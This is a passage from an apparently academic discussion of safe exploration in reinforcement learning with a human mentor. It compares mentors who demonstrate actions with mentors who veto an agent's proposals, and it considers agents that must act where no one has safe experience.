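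The two-environment argument is a partial defence, because it proves that the missing information has to come from somewhere. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, and that asking them is often easier than specifying it formally. The mentor doesn't need to explain the danger or even recognise it. Cohen and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity alone may keep a person from ever carrying out a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions, but the same person might fail to block it if an agent proposed it one step at a time. For such dangers, a mentor who demonstrates offers more protection than one who vetoes the agent's proposals.

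This defence covers only tasks that someone can already do safely. An agent sent where nobody has experience, or asked to do something no person can do, has no mentor who meets the conditions. Plaut and colleagues leave learning without a mentor to future work, but suggest that an agent might learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. That requires an environment where small mistakes warn of large ones, and the two environments at the start of this section give no warning.
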